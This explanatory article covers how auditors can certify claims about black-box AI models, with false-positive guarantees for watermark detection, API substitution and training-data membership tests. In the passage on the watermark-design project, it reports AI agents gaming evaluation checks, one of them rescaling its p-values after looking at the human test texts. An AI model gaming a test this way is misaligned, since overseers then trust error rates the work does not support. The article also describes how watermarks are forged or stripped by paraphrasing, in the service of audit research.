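# Which claims about a black-box AI model can be certified with a controlled false-positive rate

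## What does it mean to certify a claim about a model that can only be queried?

A black-box AI model is one that outsiders can use but whose training data, code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) they can't see. They send an input, usually a piece of text called a prompt, and get an output back. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations too.

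People still want to establish facts about such models that the developer disputes or does not disclose. A newspaper may want to show that a company trained its model on the paper's articles. A customer may suspect that an API, the interface programs use to query a model, no longer serves the advertised model. Regulators want to know how often a model gives dangerous advice. Outside audits are also becoming an obligation. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

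Queries give evidence on all these questions, but a model's replies are partly random and an auditor sees only a sample of them, so any conclusion may be wrong. Statistical methods cannot remove that risk, but they can sometimes limit it in advance. To certify a claim is to assert it by a procedure whose chance of asserting it when it is false is at most a chosen level, say 5% or one in a million, under assumptions that the auditor states and that account for most of the difficulty.

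### The claim and its negation

An auditor can certify a claim by hypothesis testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recommends this framework for AI audits, partly because it fits the legal ideas of presumption and burden of proof. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the claim is false. If the data would be surprising enough under that hypothesis, the auditor rejects it and asserts the claim.

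The null hypothesis is always the negation of the claim the auditor wants to certify. If the claim is that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the null is that it fails at least 1% of the time. The false-positive rate is the probability of asserting the claim when the null is true, and the limit on it must hold for every failure rate the null includes, from 1% to 100%. Suppose the auditor draws 300 prompts at random from the population of interest and asserts the claim only if the model fails on none of them. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this test with probability 0.99 to the power 300, about 4.9%, and a model that fails more often would be less likely to pass. The test's false-positive rate is therefore below 5%.

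A p-value is a number computed from the data. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below any level *a* is at most *a*. An auditor who asserts claims only when the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The p-value in the example is 0.049, which meets this threshold.

The chance that a certified claim is false depends on how many of the tested claims are true, as well as on the test's error rates. A p-value of 0.049 therefore does not mean a 4.9% chance that the claim is false. If 1,000 authors each test whether a model trained on their book, and only ten of the models did, a test with a 5% false-positive rate that catches eight of the ten will also produce about fifty false accusations. An auditor who expects most suspicions to be groundless should require a false-positive rate far below 5%.

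A good test also has high power, which is the probability of asserting the claim when the claim is true. If the model in the example fails on one in a thousand prompts, it passes the 300-prompt test 74% of the time. If it fails on one in two hundred, it passes only 22% of the time, even though it still meets the 1% limit. Using more prompts, with a rule that tolerates a few failures, would increase the power.

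Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not by itself show that it is true, because the test may have low power. Suppose the null is that a model fails at most 1% of the time, and an auditor sends it 20 prompts and sees no failures. The auditor cannot reject the null, but a model that fails 10% of the time would also get through 20 prompts without a failure 12% of the time. Cen and Alur find this confusion in the rules implementing New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The rules ask for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name a null hypothesis. If the null is that the tool complies, an audit of a compliant tool has no significant result to find, however much data the employer supplies, and the employer does best by supplying little. If the null is that the tool does not comply, the employer has a strong incentive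 to supply more data. Choosing between these nulls is a legal decision, and it determines which statistical test is appropriate.

Some violations would escape a test no matter how much data the auditor collected. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that a developer could hide an encrypted copy of a dataset in a model's weights, and that an auditor would have almost no chance of detecting it, even with access to the weights.

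### A permutation test by hand

A formula gives the probability of a clean run on the 300 prompts. Often there is no such formula, because the score's distribution under the null hypothesis is unknown. A permutation test builds that distribution from the data.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer trained a model on a benchmark, a public file of test questions in a certain order. The auditor scores the file by the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then scores 19 shuffles of the questions the same way. The published order scores higher than all 19 shuffles.

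If the model was never trained on the file and the published order was arbitrary, the twenty scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Each score then has a one in twenty chance of being the highest (less if ties are possible), so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If two of the shuffles had scored at least as high as the published order, the p-value would have been 3/20. In general, if *b* out of *M* shuffles score at least as high as the original, p = (1 + b)/(1 + M).

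Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this p-value is valid for any number of items and any scoring function, provided the auditor fixes the function before seeing the data. A poor scoring function lowers the test's power but doesn't raise its false-positive rate. For example, an auditor who scored the file by its number of commas would get the same score for all twenty orderings and a p-value of 1, so the test would detect nothing but also make no false accusation.

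The "1 +" in the formula counts the original ordering as one of the possibilities. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever none of the 19 shuffles gave a result at least as extreme as the original, which would imply that error was impossible. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) reports that much published software made this mistake, understating p-values by about one divided by the number of permutations. With the correct formula, 19 shuffles can never give a p-value below 1/20, and a p-value of one in a million requires 999,999 shuffles.

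Exchangeability does not require independence. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are not independent, since each draw changes which names remain, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally probable.

### Evidence as winnings

Another measure of evidence, the e-value, suits an auditor who wants to watch evidence build up. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as a bet. A ticket costs one dollar, and its payout in dollars is the e-value, which depends on the data. If the null is true, the average payout is at most one dollar, so by Markov's inequality the chance of collecting twenty dollars or more is at most one in twenty.

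The auditor can keep betting, putting the winnings into each new ticket. By Ville's inequality (1939), if the null hypothesis is true, an auditor who starts with one dollar has a probability of at most *a* of ever reaching 1/*a* dollars, however long the betting continues. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes this, in more technical terms, as an extension of Markov's inequality from a single moment to all moments at once. An auditor who rejects the null on reaching twenty dollars therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

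Suppose the advertised model replies "heads" exactly half the time when asked to flip a coin, and an auditor suspects that the API serves a different model that favors heads. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets on each reply. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5, which averages to 1 if the API serves the advertised model. Eight heads in a row turn the dollar into $25.63, and the auditor can then stop and reject the claim that the API serves the advertised model. If the substitute gives heads three times in four, the money grows by about 14% per reply in the long run and reaches $20 after about 23 replies.

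Being free to stop at any moment means getting weaker evidence from the same replies. An auditor who had committed in advance to exactly five replies, and got five heads, could reject with a p-value of 1/32, while the gambler at that point holds only 7.59 dollars. But an ordinary p-value loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking it and stops when it happens to be low, whereas the guarantee on the gambler's wealth holds whenever the auditor stops.

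### What the auditor can see

The tests an auditor can run depend on what a query returns. With the least access, the auditor has only text, perhaps a single reply or a document that a model may have written. If the API accepts the same prompt many times, the auditor can collect repeated samples and estimate how often each reply occurs. The coin-flip bet requires only these repeated samples.

Log-probability access also shows how much probability the model assigns to a given text. A passage of 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), with a typical probability of one in four for each, has a total probability of about 10 to the power −301. Sampling could not estimate a number this small, but a log-probability interface supplies it directly. The permutation test on the benchmark file depends on this access. An auditor with the weights, the highest level of access, can compute any log-probability,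 study the model's internal activity and train it further. Cen and Alur treat these kinds of access as tiers, each strictly stronger than the one below.

Researchers differ on whether access to log-probabilities counts as black-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class it as "grey-box" in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, whereas Oren and colleagues call their setting black-box even though their test requires log-probabilities. The second usage is more convenient for certification, because the weights, training data and code remain hidden whether or not log-probabilities are available.

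Charnock and colleagues note that caps on the number of queries can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. They also note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limits on queries and time reduce the power of a valid test but do not raise its false-positive rate.

### Where knowledge of the null hypothesis comes from

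An auditor with log-probability access may find that a model gives the opening page of a novel a very high probability. To tell whether this is evidence of training on the novel, the auditor would have to compare it with the probability the same model would have given the page had its developer left the novel out, but no outsider can retrain a large commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make this problem central to their case against many existing methods. Cen and Alur make the more general point that a false-positive rate is undefined without some account of how the evidence arises. Any proposed test therefore depends on how the auditor knows what the data would look like if the claim were false. That knowledge can come from four places.

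Someone may have deliberately introduced randomness and recorded it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to every article. Later the publisher ranks the true number against the alternatives by how well the model predicts each. If the developer never trained on the article, the model's scores cannot depend on the draw, so the true number ranks among the top *k* of *N* possibilities with probability at most k/N. For the top thousand of a billion, that is one in a million. The test requires no knowledge of the training data or of how the model works, but the draw must be uniform and independent of the training, and the record must be good enough to persuade a sceptic that nobody chose the number afterwards. A random string planted for this purpose is called a canary. Watermarks also use recorded randomness, in the form of a secret random key that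 determines a statistical pattern.

A test can rely on a symmetry that nobody planned, if it arises from how people produced the data. The null hypothesis of Oren and colleagues' benchmark test is that the model is independent of the dataset, and the test assumes that the questions were equally likely to appear in any order. If the compilers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a model that never saw the file may still assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, which makes the p-value invalid. In their own training experiment, Oren and colleagues could guarantee the symmetry by shuffling the test sets beforehand, but nobody can do that for a file that went online years ago.

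An auditor of an API may be able to run a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the model that the provider advertises. In *Betting against the simulator*, Bortolato (2026) compares each reply from an API with eight replies from a local copy to the same prompt. If the API serves the advertised model, the nine replies are exchangeable. The guarantee depends on using the same prompt. When Bortolato compared the API's replies with local replies to randomly chosen prompts, the test raised a false alarm in every run. The null hypothesis is that the API is genuine, so the test can certify that the model was substituted but not that it wasn't.

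To certify a failure rate, the auditor samples prompts at random from a stated population, such as last month's customer-service conversations. Because the randomness comes from the sampling, the calculation for the 300 prompts holds for any model, as long as the model answers each prompt afresh and the auditor can recognise a failure. The certificate covers only that population, so 300 refund conversations without a failure don't limit how often the model fails on medical questions or with users who are trying to make it fail.

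### Proved, approximate and measured error rates

Even when the null hypothesis is known, guarantees on the false-positive rate differ in strength. The permutation test, the canary ranking, the 300-prompt rule and Ville's inequality give finite-sample guarantees, which hold for the amount of data actually collected. An asymptotic guarantee becomes exact only in the limit, as the data grow. Oren and colleagues propose the permutation test and also a faster method with an asymptotic guarantee. The faster method cuts the benchmark into pieces, compares the published order with the average shuffled order inside each piece, and combines the differences with a t-test, a standard test of whether an average is zero. Its p-values are not limited by the number of shuffles, as those of the permutation test are. In one experiment it gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, for which the permutation test would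 have needed on the order of a hundred billion shuffles. However, they prove only that the error in the false-positive rate vanishes as the number of pieces grows, and they used fifty. Such an approximation may be good for p-values near 5% and far off for p-values near 10⁻¹¹.

A measured error rate, which a researcher gets by running the test on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes, is weaker still. This is a reasonable way to estimate power, and Oren and colleagues do it by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on test sets they planted. But it can badly misestimate the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which, because of randomness in training, a model has a one-half chance of predicting a certain text well despite never training on it, while it predicts every other unseen text badly. A test that flags a text as training data whenever the model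 predicts it well has a false-positive rate of one half on that text, but a researcher who measured the rate on the other texts would report zero.

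## Can a text be shown to come from a watermarked model?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Readers can't see it, but anyone with the developer's secret key can measure it. Anthropic has committed to marking the text of every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Several other large developers have signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

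An auditor who holds the key can test the text without querying the model. Because the developer drew the key at random before the text existed, the auditor can in principle calculate the false-positive rate exactly, though in practice the calculation can go wrong in several ways.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a design that is easy to analyse. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The watermark changes this procedure as follows:

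1. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

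With δ = 2, the odds of drawing a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the green tokens held a quarter of the probability before, they now hold 71%. But if one token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing. This protects the quality of the text, but predictable passages therefore carry little evidence of a watermark.

The detector rebuilds the lists from the key and the text, then counts the green tokens. The null hypothesis is that the text came about without knowledge of the green-list rule. In that case, about γT of the T tokens should be green. If G tokens are green, the test statistic is

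z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example with 36 tokens, 28 of them green. With γ = 1/4, the expected number of green tokens is 9, so z = 19/√6.75, or about 7.3. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a count this high is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. (The paper reports 7.4 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.) But if each token is independently green with probability 1/4, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the exact chance of 28 or more green tokens is 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, about 350 times larger.

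Either number is strong evidence about a single text. But someone who screens millions of texts and sets a strict threshold from the normal curve will get more false alarms than planned. The approximation can also err in the other direction. With γ = 1/2, sixteen green tokens out of sixteen give z = 4. The normal curve puts the chance of that at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the exact chance is half as large.

The test can also be powerful. With γ = 1/2, δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token watermarked texts. The texts they missed were mostly predictable, often passages the model had memorised.

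### Why the author's style doesn't matter

The binomial calculation applies to any text produced without the key, in any language or style, whether by a person or another AI model. The key is random with respect to that text, so each token lands on its green list with probability γ. Whether a token is on its green list is what Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, call a pivot, meaning that its distribution under the null hypothesis is the same whatever process produced the text. The calculation therefore doesn't need the probability distribution of all human writing, which nobody can write down.

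Li and colleagues apply the idea to a watermark that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised and OpenAI implemented internally. The watermark uses a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the highest value of U raised to the power 1/P, where P is the probability the model gives that token. For example, if two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and their random numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, the results are 0.42 and 0.59, so the program picks the less likely token.

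Averaged over the random numbers, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, whereas the green-list method distorts those probabilities. But the chosen tokens tend to have large values of U, which a detector with the key can recover. The detector adds up −ln(1 − U) over the tokens in the text. For text written without the key, each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the sum over T tokens follows a gamma distribution that depends only on T.

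A text of 100 tokens would then score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 160 has an exact p-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas a z-test would give 10⁻⁹. Li and colleagues derive a rule for combining the numbers that is more likely than Aaronson's sum to detect watermarked text. The pivot controls false positives under either rule.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic describes it as related to Aaronson's proposal because the key changes only the source of the randomness used to choose among plausible words.

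### Repeated phrases

These calculations assume that each token's result is random and independent of the others. But when a phrase recurs, the hash function receives the same input and gives the same token the same result.

Suppose a human-written text has 256 tokens, and 100 of them are a single token repeated, such as a line break. With γ = 1/4, the key has a one in four chance of making that token green, which adds 100 green tokens at once. With about 39 more from the rest of the text, the total is 139, compared with the formula's expected count of 64, and z is 10.8. One key in four would therefore produce a very strong false detection.

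*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with each of ten keys, making a million checks for each setting. Earlier studies had checked false positives on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. The z-tests produced far more false positives than their stated rates implied. Exact binomial and gamma p-values reduced the excess but did not remove it. One unwatermarked passage, a short entry on a genus of insects followed by many line breaks, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

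The remedy is to score each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested this but did not test its effect separately. Fernandez and colleagues combined this rule with exact p-values and found that measured false-positive rates matched the stated ones. The exception was a variant that uses the same green list throughout the text, which still produced slightly too many false positives.

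*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a watermark that hides a message of 16 to 32 bits, which could identify a user. Each block of *n* tokens encodes a point, and all the points lie on a line whose slope and intercept are the message. The detector reports a watermark if at least *k* of the *N* points it recovers lie on one line. If the points from unmarked text were independent and uniformly random, the false-positive probability would be at most C(N, k) × 2^(−n(k−2)), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* points from *N*.

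The researchers tested this bound on 6,791 human-written answers, and the measured false-positive rate exceeded it in seven of eight settings. Several of the excesses could be chance. In one 16-bit setting, for example, 35 texts crossed the threshold, where the bound allows about 27. The result in the strictest 24-bit setting is much harder to attribute to chance. The bound there is 9 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of even one text crossing the threshold would have been about 0.06% if the bound had held, but one did.

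Janas and colleagues attribute the excess to the fact that points from real text are neither independent nor uniform. Their detector also keeps repeated points, so repetition may contribute. They recommend the formula for target rates of 1% or 0.1%, but not for 0.01%.

### The average key and the key in use

A pivot's guarantee averages over keys, so for any fixed text, only a small share of the possible keys would cause a false alarm. But a developer may draw one key and use it on millions of texts.

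*AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) uses a deliberately bad watermark to show that a low false-positive rate over random keys doesn't guarantee a low rate for the key in use. The key sorts the vocabulary into a hundred classes at random, and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Any given text has a 1/100 chance of being flagged over the random choice of key. But if the key in use puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

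They therefore also require that, for any population of unwatermarked texts and any level *a*, the chance of drawing a key whose false-positive rate on that population exceeds *a* is at most some small number *b*. A developer can always meet this requirement by dividing every p-value by *b*. The average false-positive rate over keys is then at most *a* × *b*, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction *b* of keys can have a rate above *a*. With *b* = 5%, the p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ from the 36-token example becomes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

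Gloaguen and colleagues also tested existing watermarks with 1,000 keys, running each key on 10,000 Wikipedia articles in ten languages and 10,000 unwatermarked AI replies. The configurations they tested of the Gumbel-type watermark and SynthID-Text failed. TextSeal, a variant of the Gumbel-type watermark that switches between two keys, passed.

Deployed keys may still be fairly reliable despite these failures. AI agents designed 52 new watermarks for the study, and 51 of them passed with a multiplier of 1.08 or less. When each text uses many different random numbers, a single key behaves much like the average key. The guaranteed multiplier of 20 lowered the detection of paraphrased text by 16 percentage points on average, compared with the smallest multiplier that passed. A developer can choose a detector with a proven false-positive rate for the key in use, or a more powerful one whose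 rate has only empirical support.

In an early round of the same project, which had weaker checks, one agent combined its watermark with a classifier that recognised the style of AI prose. The combined detector was calibrated to flag at most 1% of human texts, but it flagged 31% of AI replies that carried no watermark. The classifier does not use the key, so no pivot guarantees its false-positive rate. Another agent looked at the human test texts and rescaled its p-values so that exactly four of those texts fell below the threshold.

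### Searching many keys

A developer may give each user a separate key to trace texts to accounts. To check an unknown text, the detector tries every key and keeps the best score. Suppose each key has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and there are 100,000 users. If false positives are independent across keys, an unwatermarked text has a 63% chance of matching at least one key.

The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of keys searched. The 36-token example has an exact p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹. After a search over 100,000 keys, this becomes 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still strong evidence, but a search over a billion keys would leave much weaker evidence, at 0.046. An investigator who names one suspect in advance and tests only that user's key needs no correction.

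Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, propose separating the detection of watermarked text from the identification of the user. Some tokens carry a mark common to all users, and others carry the user's own mark. The detector first tests for the common mark, so its false-positive rate on unmarked text doesn't grow with the number of users. Identifying a particular user still involves searching all the keys, and any claim about that user has to account for the search.

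The same arithmetic applies to a developer who could choose the key after seeing a disputed text. By trying a million keys, the developer could expect to find one with a p-value near one in a million. As with a canary, the developer needs a record showing that the key predates the text.

### What a match means

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the text depends on the key, but not who sent the text or whose ideas it contains. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about users, and Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

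A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press offices could mark human-drafted releases by using Claude to clean up, translate or format them. Light proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable mark, because a few corrections may give the detector too little to count.

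Someone who has learned the watermark's rule could also forge it. The test would then correctly reject the null hypothesis, even though the model may not have written any of the text. Another model may also learn the pattern by training on watermarked text, which makes some claims about training data testable.

The absence of a detected watermark is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. The text may come from an AI system that uses a different key or no watermark. It may also be too short or too predictable, as with code and factual statements, which often leave the model little choice of words. Editing also weakens the signal. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues at a 1% false-positive rate, a SynthID-Text detector caught 95% of English replies from a Llama model. The rate fell to 71% after another model paraphrased the replies, and to 12% after half their words were deleted at random.

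Stricter thresholds miss more watermarked text. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, Fernandez and colleagues detected 41% of chatbot replies with one green-list setting, but only 5% after they randomly replaced about 30% of the tokens.

### Testing for a watermark without the key

An outsider usually has no key. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes how an auditor can check a text if the provider cooperates by offering an API that can turn the watermark on and off. The auditor collects samples of both kinds and measures which set the text resembles more. This replaces the pivot's known distribution with one estimated from the model's output, and human writing may not resemble either set.

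Without such a switch, an outsider can test whether an API watermarks its output. The null hypothesis is then about the model rather than a text, and the auditor must know how an unwatermarked model would behave.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of watermark that use only prompts and text replies. In the test for green-list watermarks, the model completes a sentence with one of four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase that varies, such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit. The digits fill the short stretch of preceding tokens that determines the green list, so if the model has a watermark, changing the digit should shift its choice of fruit in the same way for every starting phrase. The test counts these consistent shifts and computes a permutation p-value by shuffling the results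 among the combinations of phrase and digit.

Another family draws its randomness from a fixed sequence, which the provider starts at a random position for each reply. A prompt can produce only as many different replies as there are starting positions. With 256 positions, 1,000 replies to the same prompt would contain about 251 different texts, whereas an unwatermarked model could produce 1,000. The third family turns the watermark off when a short sequence of tokens recurs, so the auditor compares the model's choices before and after the repetition.

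Gloaguen and colleagues detected watermarks that they had added to open models themselves. They found no watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro using the same tests, but none of the providers had stated that its model was watermarked, so nobody could tell whether the tests had missed one.

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 has a new watermark, which made a better trial possible. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the green-list test to this model. None of the ten initial configurations detected a watermark, although the same test detected SynthID-Text in a local model's output at similar sample sizes.

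Experiments on the local model suggest one possible reason. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of preceding tokens has already occurred. If the software also counts sequences in the prompt, asking the model to copy the digits turns the watermark off where the test measures it. When the local software was changed to count prompt sequences, the p-value went from 0.0005 to 1, while the watermark remained active elsewhere. Whether Claude's software works this way is unknown.

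Attempts to repair the test produced false positives. When the prompt described the digits in words, the test also flagged an unwatermarked local model, because naming a digit influenced which fruit the model chose. A version that compared two lines within one reply passed the local checks but reported a watermark on Fable and on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. A small p-value in these tests shows that the model's choices depend on the digits, but it certifies a watermark only if an unwatermarked model's choices would not depend on them.

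Desyatirikov's final version asks the model to rewrite a 40-digit number without its spaces, so that the model produces a new sequence. The planned statistic gave a p-value of 0.0005 for Fable and 1 for both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5, another model then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. The plan had ruled out a positive verdict in that case, so the result counted as inconclusive. A later check also found that an unwatermarked Qwen model could show a shift as large as Fable's.

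By 8 November, Anthropic had also listed Haiku and Sonnet as watermarked. When Desyatirikov queried them again, one of them now showed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a watermark than the original p-value, but an outsider can make it only if the provider adds a watermark to an existing model and announces the change.

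## Why can ordinary membership inference not prove that a model was trained on a text?

Most authors who suspect that a developer trained a model on their work did not plant anything in the text before publishing it. They have no secret key or recorded random draw, so they can only look at how the model scores the text itself. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers call items in the training data members and all others non-members.

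### Comparing an item with itself

Training pushes a model to give its training data a higher probability. The simplest membership test therefore uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text or to the correct label of an image. If the loss falls below a threshold, the tester concludes that the item was in the training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this test proves little. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and held out another 25,000. The threshold test correctly classified 60% of the photographs as members or non-members of the training set. But among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Some photographs are easy, and a model gives them a low loss whether or not it trained on them.

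Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, allows for this by comparing models that trained on an item with models that did not:

1. The tester trains many models on random halves of a dataset, so that half of the models train on any given item.
2. For the item in question, the tester records each model's confidence in the correct label, as log-odds. One bell curve describes the models that trained on the item, and another describes the models that did not.
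3. The tester queries the target model and calculates how much more probable its confidence is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose models that trained on a photograph give its label log-odds of 3 on average, models that didn't give it 1, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives it 3.5, a confidence of about 97%, that result is 20 times as probable if the model trained on the photograph than if it didn't. Only 0.6% of models that never trained on the photograph would be at least that confident.

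With 256 extra models, LiRA detected 8.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The loss threshold detected none at that rate.

Carlini and colleagues could measure these rates because they controlled the training. Each extra model took about six minutes to train, so they could see how models behave when a given photograph is left out of the training data. They had also chosen the target model's training data at random, so the non-members they used to count false alarms differed from the members only by chance. Under these conditions, membership inference is a sound way to measure how much private data a training method leaks. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but they object to using membership inference to prove that a commercial model was trained on particular data.

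### The models an outsider cannot train

The objection starts from the definition of the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the disputed text and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it. The text is fixed, and the chance lies in the training, which would produce a somewhat different model each time. The false-positive rate is therefore

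Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f drawn from Train(D₀),

where x is the text, D₀ is the dataset without it, f is a model trained on D₀, T is the test's score and S is the set of scores that lead to an accusation.

To estimate this probability directly, an auditor would need many models trained on D₀. But an outsider does not know what else is in D₀ or, usually, how the model was trained. Even with both pieces of information, the outsider would have to pay to train a large model many times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can bound the false-positive rate of a membership test on an arbitrary text. The obstacle is practical, so it is smaller when a developer publishes its data and methods.

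An outsider can still test the one available model on many other unseen texts, but the resulting false-positive rate can differ from the rate for the text in question. In the toy case from the first section, one odd text has a low loss in half of the training runs that leave it out. In the other half, its loss is as high as that of every other unseen text. Testing those other texts gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0, but the true rate for the odd text is 1/2.

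A random draw would repair this test. Suppose the owner has 100 candidate texts, including the odd one, and draws one at random to publish. The auditor makes an accusation if the published text has the lowest loss of the 100, breaking ties at random. If the developer trains on none of them, there are two ways to get a false positive:

- The owner draws the odd text, with probability 1/100. It then has the lowest loss outright in half of all training runs and wins a 100-way tie in a few others, so the false-positive rate is 50.5%.
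- The owner draws another text, with probability 99/100. It can only win by a tie-break, which happens 0.5% of the time.

The overall false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.505 + 0.99 × 0.005, or 1%. The odd text is as misleading as before, but the owner has only a 1% chance of drawing it.

Comparing texts within a single model can therefore give a valid test, provided that the disputed text is exchangeable with the comparison texts and the model does not depend on which of these texts the owner published. Researchers have looked for comparison texts in three places, and Zhang and colleagues argue that each choice either violates one of these conditions or yields a test of little use.

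### Texts from after the cutoff date

A model cannot have trained on a text written after the developer collected the training data, so later texts are an obvious source of non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia texts from before 2017 as members and texts from after 2023 as non-members.

Old and new texts also differ in ways unrelated to training. For example, a sentence about a referendum held in February 2023 is clearly not from 2016. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) separated members from non-members in such test sets using simple classifiers that never query the model. On several of the test sets, these classifiers did better than the best published attacks. A low false-positive rate on articles from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how often the test would flag an article from 2016 that the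 model never trained on. The model may predict the older article well because it trained on other accounts of the same events.

The same problem affects recent results on commercial models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the model's text replies. For each word in a passage, the attack gives the model the preceding text, samples the next word several times, and measures how close the samples are to the true word.

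The reported AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One version of the attack reached 0.90 on GPT-5-Chat, and another reached 0.87 on Claude 4.5 Haiku. But the presumed members describe events from 2015 and 2016, while the non-members describe events from March to September 2025. A model trained on plenty of other text about 2015 and 2016, but not on these passages, might also have produced a high AUC.

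### Texts from just before and after the cutoff

Narrowing the time window reduces this difference. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues discuss, Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the month before the OpenLLaMA model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart.

This comparison works only for material that appears regularly and dates from just before the cutoff, so it cannot help the author of a 1997 novel. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material, so some supposed non-members may be members.

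The test may also have little power. A cutoff date is the date of the newest data, and the developer may have collected some sources much earlier. If it last collected arXiv papers a year before the cutoff, none of the tested papers are members, even if the model trained on thousands of older ones. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so they are likely to appear fewer times in the training data, which makes the model less likely to memorise them.

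### Unpublished drafts

Authors may have drafts they never published, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these for comparison. If a model has a much lower loss on a newspaper's published articles than on the newspaper's unpublished drafts, it presumably trained on the articles.

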